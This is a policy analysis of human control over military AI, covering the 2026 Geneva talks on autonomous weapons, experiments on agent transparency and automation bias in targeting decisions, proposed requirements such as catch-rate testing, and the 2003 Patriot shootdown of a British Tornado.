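Supporters of a ban think that human approval becomes a formality at some speeds. If 60 attack drones reached a base over two minutes, an operator who had to approve each shot would have two seconds per drone. Ten operators who divided the drones perfectly would have 20 seconds per drone. A better display might help them press the button sooner, but it would hardly give them time to judge. It might even do harm by letting the public and the courts believe that a person had made a real decision.

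The best-known advocate of a ban is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups that wants a treaty and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said in November 2026 that forces were already using autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", and that delaying a treaty put civilians at risk. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quotes both her and Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, who said that the lack of a treaty "threatens human control and human life".

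The example of the base also shows a gap in the argument from speed. Few people would forbid the base to shoot down the drones automatically, because nobody is inside them. The argument for a ban therefore needs a further premise, that nobody should be killed by a decision that no person really made. This is a moral claim, so trials showing that a machine is more accurate than soldiers would not refute it. Someone who rejects the premise may still oppose a particular weapon because it makes too many mistakes, but would have to change their mind if it became accurate enough.

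Designers can reply that a cap on the pace of recommendations would leave analysts time to judge each one. This would work for planned strikes, where the force chooses the pace, but not for a defence against incoming drones, where the enemy chooses it. A supporter of a ban may also reasonably doubt that commanders would keep the cap once they were losing.

An effective ban is also difficult to write. If a treaty forbade only weapons that attack without human action, a ministry could comply by adding a two-second human approval. If the treaty required a real decision, somebody would have to specify how much time, information and authority that decision needs. Human-factors specialists and advocates of meaningful human control are trying to write these same requirements. A ban on autonomous weapons would also leave out targeting software, even though an analyst who approves hundreds of its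 recommendations in a shift may exercise as little judgment as the operator at the base. And a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous, so inspectors would learn little about its autonomy by looking at it.

### How governments divide

Most governments that take part in the debate say they want some form of human control, but they disagree about what that control should consist of and whether the law should require it. The main UN forum for the debate is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. The draft wording in its expert talks, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", leaves "appropriate" as open to interpretation as the American directive does. The Red Cross still prefers "meaningful human control".

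In November 2026 the parties met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states in favour. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covered these weapons. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counts all 98 as supporters, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes them more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiations.

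The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the text weakened over the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets to show that they had not agreed on them. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

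A group of government experts will therefore draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended this as a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are fair, because the experts must now produce a text but any party can still stop it from becoming law. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel landmines. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia would probably stay out.

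Summits on responsible military AI avoid vetoes by producing declarations that each government can endorse or ignore. The organisers held five regional consultations before the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises them. Participants wanted to move from principles to practical tools. They worked through a fictional scenario, which reinforced the importance of design choices, user interfaces and documentation for accountability. But some countries lack the experts, data and infrastructure to do this work, and many prefer talks between governments at the UN.

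The leaders of the United States and China also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that President Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account was that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Such an agreement would also require little human judgement, since an operator who approves a shot in two seconds is still "involved".

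These texts and statements differ greatly in legal force.

| Text or statement | What it is | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | Treaties and customary law | Parties to armed conflicts, whatever weapons they use |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Department policy | The US defence department, which can revise it |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Presidential order | US agencies, but it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court |
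| Senate committee provisions (June 2026) | Draft legislation | Nobody, unless they become law |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action (2024) | Declaration that 63 states endorsed | Nobody |
| Geneva conference decision (November 2026) | Mandate for expert talks | The parties, but only to hold the talks |
| US and Chinese statements (November 2026) | Separate accounts of a meeting | Nobody |

### The facts in dispute

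Part of the disagreement is moral, but much of it depends on questions that someone could investigate:

- Do machines choose targets more accurately than soldiers in the same conditions, including when an enemy is trying to deceive them? If they do, the case for speed becomes much stronger.
- How long do design requirements delay equipment, and how many lives does the delay cost? Two weeks of trials are much easier to justify than a year.
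- Do assessments that start with affected people find dangers that ordinary testing misses? If not, they add little except time.
- How quickly can people approve recommendations and still notice the wrong ones, and how far can better design or training raise that speed? If design makes little difference, the case for banning the fastest uses becomes stronger.
- Do armed forces keep their limits on pace, place and human approval when a war goes badly? A requirement that lasts only until the first emergency protects nobody.
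- Do commanders and officials in fact answer for harm that AI helps to cause? Command responsibility can replace other safeguards only if they do.

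## Does explaining an AI system to its operators improve their decisions?

Many proposals for helping operators catch wrong recommendations involve showing them more about the software. An interface can show what a system is doing, why, what it predicts will happen next, and how uncertain that prediction is. For example, if planning software recommends a drone to search for a boat, the screen might display only the drone and its route. It could also explain that the area is foggy and only this drone has radar, and predict that the search will take twenty minutes, or twice that in strong wind. An operator who knows that the fog has lifted could then see that the reason for choosing this drone no longer applies, which she could not tell from the route alone.

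### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents a model, built for the US Army Research Laboratory, with three levels of information about an "agent", meaning software or a robot that acts with some independence. The model is based on a theory of situation awareness in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and predicts what will happen. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers predicted results, the chance of success and any uncertainty about them.

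An operator does not always need all three. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also expect more information to increase the operator's workload, although good graphics can limit the increase.

The purpose of the model is calibrated trust, so a transparent interface should make people trust an unreliable agent less. Chen and colleagues therefore judge success by whether operators accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Operators can fail by rejecting good advice ("disuse") or accepting bad advice ("misuse"). They can also correctly reject bad advice and then make a different mistake, as when an officer rejects one building as a target and then wrongly chooses the one next to it.

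### What the experiments found

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reported the most encouraging early result. College students directed unmanned vehicles on simulated missions, and for each mission an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information such as the commander's intent. The results below come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organisation. The figures for the basic plan are calculated from the gains it reports.

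| What the display showed | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The students were right about 68% of the time with the basic display and 86% with the fullest one. Always accepting the first plan would have been right 62.5% of the time. Seeing the reasons for a plan helped students both to accept good plans and to reject bad ones, while information about uncertainty mainly helped them to reject bad ones. Neither workload nor decision time changed significantly.

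The explanations seem to have worked because the students had received intelligence messages before each mission and could compare what they knew with what the agent had considered. An operator with no other source of information would have had much less to compare. The task was simpler than most military decisions, because a student who rejected one plan had only one other to choose. The planner was also wrong three times in eight, and few armed forces would knowingly field one with that error rate.

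Other experiments found that extra information could make operators' decisions worse. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes work by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy with help from an agent called RoboLeader. One version of the agent only recommended a change of route. When a second version added a reason, such as dense fog ahead, participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations. A third version also gave the age of the report, such as one hour, and most of the improvement disappeared. Participants may not have known what to conclude from the report's age, even though it was relevant.

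Participants reported more trust in the two versions that led to worse decisions. According to Bhaskara, they also rated the most effective version as the least usable. A project that chose its display by user preference would have picked a less effective one. In a second experiment, where participants could see information about both routes themselves, the agent's reasons brought no clear benefit and seemed to harm the performance of people prone to complacency.

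The results on uncertainty were also mixed. In a study of a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad, predictions helped people understand the robot and anticipate its actions, but adding information about uncertainty did not help further. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the unmanned-vehicle experiment with a slightly different display, people again performed best with the most information, but they took longer to decide.

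More recent research has tested explanations of the advice separately from statements of confidence in it. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 undergraduates to choose unmanned vehicles for 200 missions each, with advice that was right 75% of the time. The display always showed how the software weighted each vehicle's abilities. In half the missions, it also showed how the software made its calculations, which environmental factors it included, and how these would affect each plan. With the fuller display, the students made more accurate decisions, worked faster and reported a lower workload.

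About half the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which had no overall effect on accuracy. When confidence was lower, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a similar problem in an earlier study, in which many pilots rejected any low-confidence advice about ice on their aircraft, even though some of it was correct.

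The effect of an explanation also depends on the system's other qualities. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, that examined all three factors in its title. Reliability is particularly important for armed forces. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Gegoff and others in which fuller explanations helped people reject bad advice from less reliable software, but not from more reliable software. Participants using the more reliable software may have stopped reading the explanations closely once they expected the advice to be right. If soldiers do the same, explanations will help least with more reliable systems, which a force is most likely to field.

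### How an explanation can mislead

An explanation can improve overall accuracy and still lead to more wrong approvals. In a hypothetical example, a targeting tool makes 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. Without explanations, officers accept 80% of the sound recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly in 158 cases and approve six wrong targets. With explanations, those rates rise to 95% and 45%, so they decide correctly in 182 cases but approve nine wrong targets.

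Tatasciore and colleagues report that in two of their group's earlier studies, fuller explanations made people better at telling good advice from bad, but also more inclined to agree with advice in general. Most of the benefit came from people accepting more good advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, explanations made people worse at rejecting bad advice. A few more wrong approvals may be acceptable in exchange for speed when a tool schedules vehicle repairs, but they may lead to deaths when a tool proposes targets.

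An explanation may also be false. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects the computation that produced the output. A planner that scores vehicles by fixed weights can display those weights, which are part of the calculation itself. A large neural network has no such list, so developers usually add an approximate explanation. One method colours the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the result most. Another fits a simple model that imitates the network's behaviour in similar cases. Either can omit a factor that affected the output. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) cites research indicating that systems with explanations can be as opaque in practice as systems without them.

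This problem is worse with language models. If an officer asks a language model why it put a lorry at the top of a list, it generates the answer the same way it generates any other text. The answer may be a sensible argument for the ranking without describing how the model produced it. The UK Ministry of Defence warns in JSP 936 that credible but incorrect output from generative AI may mislead operators into poor decisions. This warning also applies to the model's explanations, since they are output too.

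The experiments on unmanned vehicles and convoys did not test for this danger. Their agents were simulations, not language models, and in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The experiments are evidence for giving operators true explanations, but they do not show what operators would do with a persuasive false one.

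Testers can check whether an explanation is faithful by changing the feature it mentions. If a tool labels a lorry as a rocket launcher and highlights the tubes on its back, testers can edit out the tubes. If the label and its score stay the same, the tubes probably did not matter. The check is imperfect because an edited picture may confuse the network in new ways. A faithful explanation can also reveal that the tool relied on a bad reason, such as the colour of the road, but this helps only if the officer recognises it as bad.

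### Should testing replace explanation?

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 puts performance ahead of explanation. It accepts that explaining an individual decision in terms that people understand can be difficult or impossible, and says that what matters is "the effectiveness and performance of these systems." It therefore treats testing as critically important, because people can then judge the overall risk of using a system even if they cannot explain a particular output.

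Trial results are a reasonable basis for deciding whether to buy or field a system. A commander who knows that a tool finds 95% of mines in trials on similar ground has better evidence than one who has read a plausible account of how it works. But the operator has to decide whether to believe a particular output, and an average from the trials does not tell her whether that output is correct.

The ministry still supports explanation. Project teams must analyse what each group that interacts with the system or its development needs to understand to act responsibly. Explanations should suit each group, and people should know that a system contains AI. If security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure, the team should find another way to help people understand the system well enough. Where software gives advice, the team should also identify alternative sources of information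 and where they come from. This recommendation deserves more attention than it gets, because the students in the unmanned-vehicle experiment could catch errors only by using information from elsewhere.

The directive does not specify how much understanding is enough or how to measure it. A contractor could give each group a different explanation without finding out whether any of the explanations improved decisions.

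### Learning a system's habits

Wood, a philosopher, proposes that soldiers should work with opaque AI the way handlers work with military dogs. A handler cannot see why a dog behaves as it does but learns from experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that this familiarity matters more than transparency. Pet owners often trust their pet more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about animal behaviour.

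The future handlers would be present while developers trained the system, where they would see its data and mistakes, learn how developers corrected them, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions were suitable and would be responsible for the result. Afterwards, they would help investigate failures and have a say in retraining. Wood accepts that explanations could help an experienced handler, but warns that they could also create a false sense of security and dull the handler's intuition. He calls for research on real teams to settle the question.

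The proposal's most useful requirement is that operators see the system fail before they rely on it. An analyst who has spent a week trying to fool a vehicle detector will probably know more about its weaknesses than one who has read the manual. But the comparison with dogs has limits, some of which Wood acknowledges. One fault can spread across many networked machines, and an enemy can corrupt the data they learn from. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines. Wood recalls a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

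Other difficulties are more practical. Software may fail without any outward sign like those a handler can learn to read in a frightened dog. A handler also needs to find out when the system was wrong, and intelligence analysts often never do. Soldiers cannot easily attend the training of a general-purpose model that a company developed before the armed forces bought it. Unlike a dog's habits, software's behaviour can also change overnight after an update.

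Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that commanders should by default avoid using such systems. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. A commander should consider an opaque system only if she would otherwise exhaust her judgement, and should first look for simpler, predictable software or for subordinates who can help. If she does not understand the system well enough to set limits on its use, she should not deploy it.

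This rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to use the system. But it relies on a commander to assess her own judgement when she is tired and under attack, and Wood and Rebera accept that some people cannot do this reliably. An overloaded commander is also poorly placed to supervise the system she has just switched on. It would be safer for her to decide in advance, while rested, which tasks to hand over and when.

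### A situation outside the tests

Suppose a vehicle-recognition tool has performed very well in trials over dry farmland, and its operators have used it there all summer. Then it snows, and villagers start hauling tree trunks on sledges behind their tractors. The tool labels the trunks as towed guns with 97% confidence. This can happen because a classifier usually divides its confidence among the categories it was trained on, and this one has no category for tree trunks on sledges.

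The average score from the trials does not help here and may make the operator too confident. If the explanation reads "long tube behind a tractor", an operator who grew up in a similar village might recognise the mistake at once, but one who did not might take the explanation as confirmation. A good operator would know that unfamiliar conditions are dangerous and would stop relying on the tool. However, using it over the summer would not have taught her how it fails in snow, and she might miss a subtler change, such as a new kind of camouflage.

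A warning that the trials included no snow would be more useful than any of these. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call such warnings undercutting defeaters. The testers can supply this one if they record the conditions they covered and the developers connect that record to the display. In research for the US Air Force, Johnson, Alarcon and colleagues likewise separate errors on things a model was trained to classify from errors on things outside its categories. They note that when a model's performance drops, accurate information about its confidence leads to more trust. An operator who sees such warnings may therefore be more willing to keep using the tool where it works.

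### What to require

A requirement that a system be "transparent" or "explainable" gives a contractor almost nothing to build or test. A useful requirement would specify who needs what information, when they need it and how it should affect their decisions. The table specifies these details for the vehicle tool, using invented figures.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Audience | Trained targeting officers; commanders and maintainers receive separate information suited to their own decisions |
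| Content | The label, the features that changed it in faithfulness tests, and a warning when the season, terrain or type of vehicle lies outside the trials |
| Timing | Before the officer decides, in a form that takes no more than 20 seconds to read, with further detail on request |
| Effect | Officers accept a third fewer wrong labels than officers without the explanation, and no fewer correct ones |

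The comparison group should see the tool's label and test record but not the explanation, so that the test measures what the explanation adds. Some trials should include unfamiliar conditions, and others should pair a wrong label with a convincing but false explanation. The tool's error rate in the test should match the rate the force expects in service, since people may read explanations less carefully when the tool is usually right.

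Such a test is feasible but not small. If officers without explanations accept 30% of wrong labels, a standard calculation shows that reliably detecting a fall to 20% takes about 290 wrong labels in each group. Fifteen officers per group could provide this if each saw 20, though the project would need somewhat more because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar. At a realistic error rate of one in twenty, each officer would also have to judge 380 correct labels. If the explanation makes no difference, the project should remove it from the main screen to save officers the 20 seconds they spend on it.

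## Do people keep judging for themselves when a machine recommends?

A targeting officer may approve a bad recommendation, even with a clear explanation on her screen, because she has stopped asking whether it is right. Another officer may reject a good recommendation because he does not trust software with decisions about killing. Human approval is a useful safeguard only if the people giving it can avoid both errors.

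### How judgement weakens

Automation bias can lead people to act wrongly or to do nothing when they should act. Researchers call the first an error of commission, as when an analyst approves a strike on a tractor because the tool labelled it a rocket launcher. The second is an error of omission, as when an analyst does not look for a family in the next building because the tool did not detect them.

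Anchoring is harder to notice. The first figure people see pulls their later estimates towards it, even when they try to correct for it. If a tool estimates that five civilians are near a target, an officer who would have guessed 20 on her own may settle on eight and feel that she has been cautious.

People also hand mental effort over to machines, often for good reasons. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that software will handle technical detail and leave people more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack is lawful. This works only if people spend that time on those questions rather than on approving more recommendations.

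People's sense of responsibility can weaken too. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which deferring to a machine protects a person from guilt if the decision goes badly. They draw on the engineer Mary Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), which discusses the ethical pitfalls of military decision aids.

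People who rarely decide alone may lose the skill over the years. Short experiments cannot measure this, but *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports a faster effect. People who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and carried its bias over to ambiguous cases. If an armed force switches off a faulty tool, it therefore cannot assume that its analysts will judge as they did before they used it.

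The opposite error is algorithm aversion, where people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification.

### When people follow bad advice

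*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated drone missions. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could then change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

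In the first experiment, which had 135 participants, people changed their answer in 58% of cases when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In the second, which had 423 participants, they changed it in 67% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and the instructions had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

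Participants had reason to be unsure. They could not see the symbol again, nobody told them whether their earlier answers were right, and their average confidence was about 55 out of 100. If the robot had been as accurate as they were, switching to its answer when they disagreed would not have made them less accurate on average. But the robot's answers were random, and participants in the second experiment rated it as better at the task than themselves. The experiments are good evidence that people credit a machine with competence it has not shown. They are weaker evidence about soldiers, because the participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

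Experience with AI may affect how much people rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. After AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% among those with the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them rely on a tool more, and only longer experience would make them rely on it less.

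However, half the advice was correct, so some participants who switched were correcting an error. Participants had also got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many were sensible to listen.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring error. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the civilians, chosen for their similar age and education. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores, they estimated that cadets had an 8.3% chance of switching to the AI's advice when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for civilians.

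This is encouraging, but it is unclear what made the cadets more careful. The cadets took part in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, most of the civilians were not American, and people who choose a military academy may differ from others before any training. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training". Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and a tested system should deserve more trust in service. But in the experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a supplier's unfounded claim might have influenced the cadets just as much.

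Cummings had encountered the problem much earlier, while working on the controls the US Navy uses to redirect Tomahawk missiles in flight. Tests of a simple decision aid for this urgent task showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

### When people ignore good advice

Dobos and colleagues, however, found that labels like those of an AI detection tool had no statistically significant effect on whether officer cadets made the correct decision about shooting. They put 81 Australian cadets in charge of a simulated remote weapon that was protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger might be carrying a gun or something harmless, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect ones, and others had none.

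The cadets had been warned that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them entirely. Doing so would have protected them from incorrect labels but also deprived them of help from correct ones. In one series of clips, cadets were much more likely to make the wrong decision when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, and accurate labels did not measurably help. However, with only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

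The largest study of military personnel also found aversion. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference.

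Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, while stressing that this is a single study with clear limits. But the experiment compared trust in the software with trust in intelligence officers. A participant who approved every strike that either recommended would show no preference for the software and would still catch no errors. The results are strong evidence against the idea that military personnel automatically defer to software, but they do not establish how often personnel notice that it is wrong. Closing the gap in trust is an improvement only if the software deserves as much trust as the intelligence officers.

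Kahn and colleagues probably overestimate how often people rejected correct advice. They report that cadets and civilians alike did so in about 45% of rounds, which looks like strong aversion too. But only about half the advice was correct, so this would mean people rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. The count seems to include people who did not switch because their first answer was already right.

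### Whether people can check

These results are easier to reconcile if people rely on advice most when they cannot check it. Moral advice is an extreme case, because there may be no agreed answer to check it against. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months, then had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, at the civilians' expense, 30 cadets changed their answer, in almost equal proportions for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

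| Experiment | Could participants check the advice? | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | No, the symbol had gone | 58% and 67% of answers changed when the robot disagreed |
| Tossell and colleagues | No, the question was moral | 48% of cadets changed their answer |
| Kahn and colleagues, easier rounds | Yes, against a guide | 8% of cadets' and 18% of civilians' answers changed when the advice was wrong |
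| Dobos and colleagues | Yes, in the video | No significant difference |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, and the experiments differ in other ways, so this is a hypothesis that needs a direct test. If it is right, officers will judge best when a tool labels vehicles in clear video and worst when it predicts who is about to become dangerous, because they then have little else to go on.

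The participants in these experiments were not in danger, and their decisions killed no one. Fear and exhaustion might make people rely more on a machine, while the prospect of a real death might make them more careful. The advisers were also simulations that gave prepared advice, whereas a current language model can answer an officer's objections. Surveys of more senior people do not resolve these uncertainties. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) found that officers at two US war colleges trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, people kept some control and there was international oversight. This helps predict what officers will accept, but not which errors they will catch.

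### Why a requirement should measure the catch rate

The catch rate is the proportion of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject. Suppose a tool recommends 200 strikes, 20 of them wrongly. Reviewers with a 50% catch rate would approve ten wrong strikes, while reviewers with a 90% catch rate would approve two. Both groups satisfy a rule that a person must approve every strike, and their approval records may look much the same.

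Counting how often reviewers overrule the tool would not show whether they catch its errors. If 20 of the tool's 200 recommendations were wrong, a reviewer who rejected 20 at random would have an override rate of 10%, the same as the tool's error rate. On average, that reviewer would catch only two of the wrong recommendations and let the other 18 through.

Better software can lead to worse results. Suppose an update cuts wrong recommendations from 20 to ten, and reviewers relax because they rarely see a mistake. If the share of errors they catch falls from 90% to 50%, five errors get through instead of two. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A force should therefore measure the catch rate again after an update that improves the software.

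The catch rate covers only errors of commission. To measure errors of omission, testers would also need to include cases where the tool has missed something important, such as civilians in a building, and record whether reviewers find it.

A test with planted errors also cannot measure restraint, which is the judgement of whether a lawful attack is worth making. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and commanders often leave lawful targets alone. In Shereshevsky's example, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day. Reviewers could catch every error on the longer list and still approve far more destruction than before if nobody asked whether each attack was worth making. His argument is theoretical.

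### What the remedies achieve and what they cost

Designers can raise the catch rate in several ways, but these experiments did not measure how long any of them takes, so the table uses invented figures. In it, analysts spend six minutes on each of the 200 recommendations, or 1,200 minutes in total, catch half the errors and approve everything else.

| Remedy | Assumption | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
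| Deciding before seeing the answer | Analysts also judge 100 cases that the software rejected | 600 minutes |
| Seeded errors | Testers plant ten wrong recommendations | 60 minutes |
| Required reason | Analysts spend half a minute explaining each of 190 approvals | 95 minutes |
| Second reviewer | A colleague checks the same 190 approvals | 1,140 minutes |
| Workload limit | Each analyst receives at most one recommendation every six minutes | None, but any excess has to wait |
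| Training | Each analyst trains for two eight-hour days a year | 960 minutes per analyst per year |

**Deciding first.** Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice. They cite research in which such measures reduced overtrust, although the task was planning healthy meals. The idea has limits, because their own participants committed to an answer first and still abandoned it in most cases where the advice differed. Analysts using a targeting tool would also know its answer in advance, since they see only the cases it has flagged. To hide the answer, the force would have to mix in cases that the software rejected, which accounts for the high cost in the table. The force would then learn how often analysts drop a correct judgement after seeing the tool's output, and might discover threats that the software had missed.

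Planting errors in a system's recommendations takes few resources and directly measures how often analysts catch them. It may also improve the catch rate, because analysts who regularly meet mistakes have a reason to keep looking for them. The review by Lyell and Coiera gives this some indirect support, though the evidence concerns varying a system's accuracy rather than planting errors. The force must make certain that nobody can act on a planted target. It must also make the fakes hard to recognise, or analysts will learn to catch only those.

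Tossell and colleagues asked cadets to explain their answers after each piece of advice. The cadets mentioned outcomes, duties, personal values and trust in their adviser, and nearly all of those who had changed their answer once changed it again. So people can find a reason for whichever answer they have just adopted. Requiring analysts to name a piece of evidence that did not come from the tool, such as a second image, would be better than asking them for a reason. Kahn and colleagues point to research in which the most effective designs promoted independent verification, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

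None of these experiments tested a second reviewer, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of the benefit. If two people each catch half the errors independently, five of the 20 get through instead of ten. But if six of the ten errors the first reviewer missed are too well disguised for anyone to notice, the second reviewer catches only two of the other four. Eight then get through, which is a small gain for nearly double the work. The second reviewer should also not see the first one's decision, because the West Point cadets switched about as often after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI system.

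**Workload limits.** Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about three percentage points more likely to switch in the harder rounds. Those rounds differed in how much of the aircraft was visible as well as in the time allowed, so the effect of time alone is unknown. In an experiment on planning Tomahawk strikes, people under time pressure turned to the automation more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. A workload limit like the one in the earlier review-time example gives analysts time to check, but someone still has to measure whether they use that time to do so.

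Training looks promising because the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. But a cadet's education lasts years and covers far more than AI, so a two-day course might not have the same effect. The Australian experiment suggests that merely warning people that a tool makes mistakes may lead them to ignore the tool. They also need practice in telling when it is likely to be wrong.

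Training cannot make up for a bad interface. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Washington research centre CSET, uses Airbus and Boeing cockpits to show that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of a system. For a targeting tool, such a standard could require each analyst, before approving any real recommendations, to catch a set share of wrong ones in tests on the version in use, without rejecting too many sound ones.

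## What wartime use shows about human approval

In war, some people believe that a missile is flying towards them, and others approve strikes that kill. Laboratory experiments don't reproduce these conditions. But governments mostly investigate approvals that killed the wrong people, so the known cases can show how human approval fails but not how often.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In 2003 its software used fixed rules, not machine learning, to classify each object on the radar by features such as speed, height and flight path. An operator had to approve each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fired at whatever it classified as a threat unless someone stopped it.

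On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both airmen. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew's screen had shown an object marked as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they thought was self-defence.

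The board found several causes that predated that minute. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, so they were far too broad for Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not cover false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed, but the symbol did not show that the classification was doubtful.

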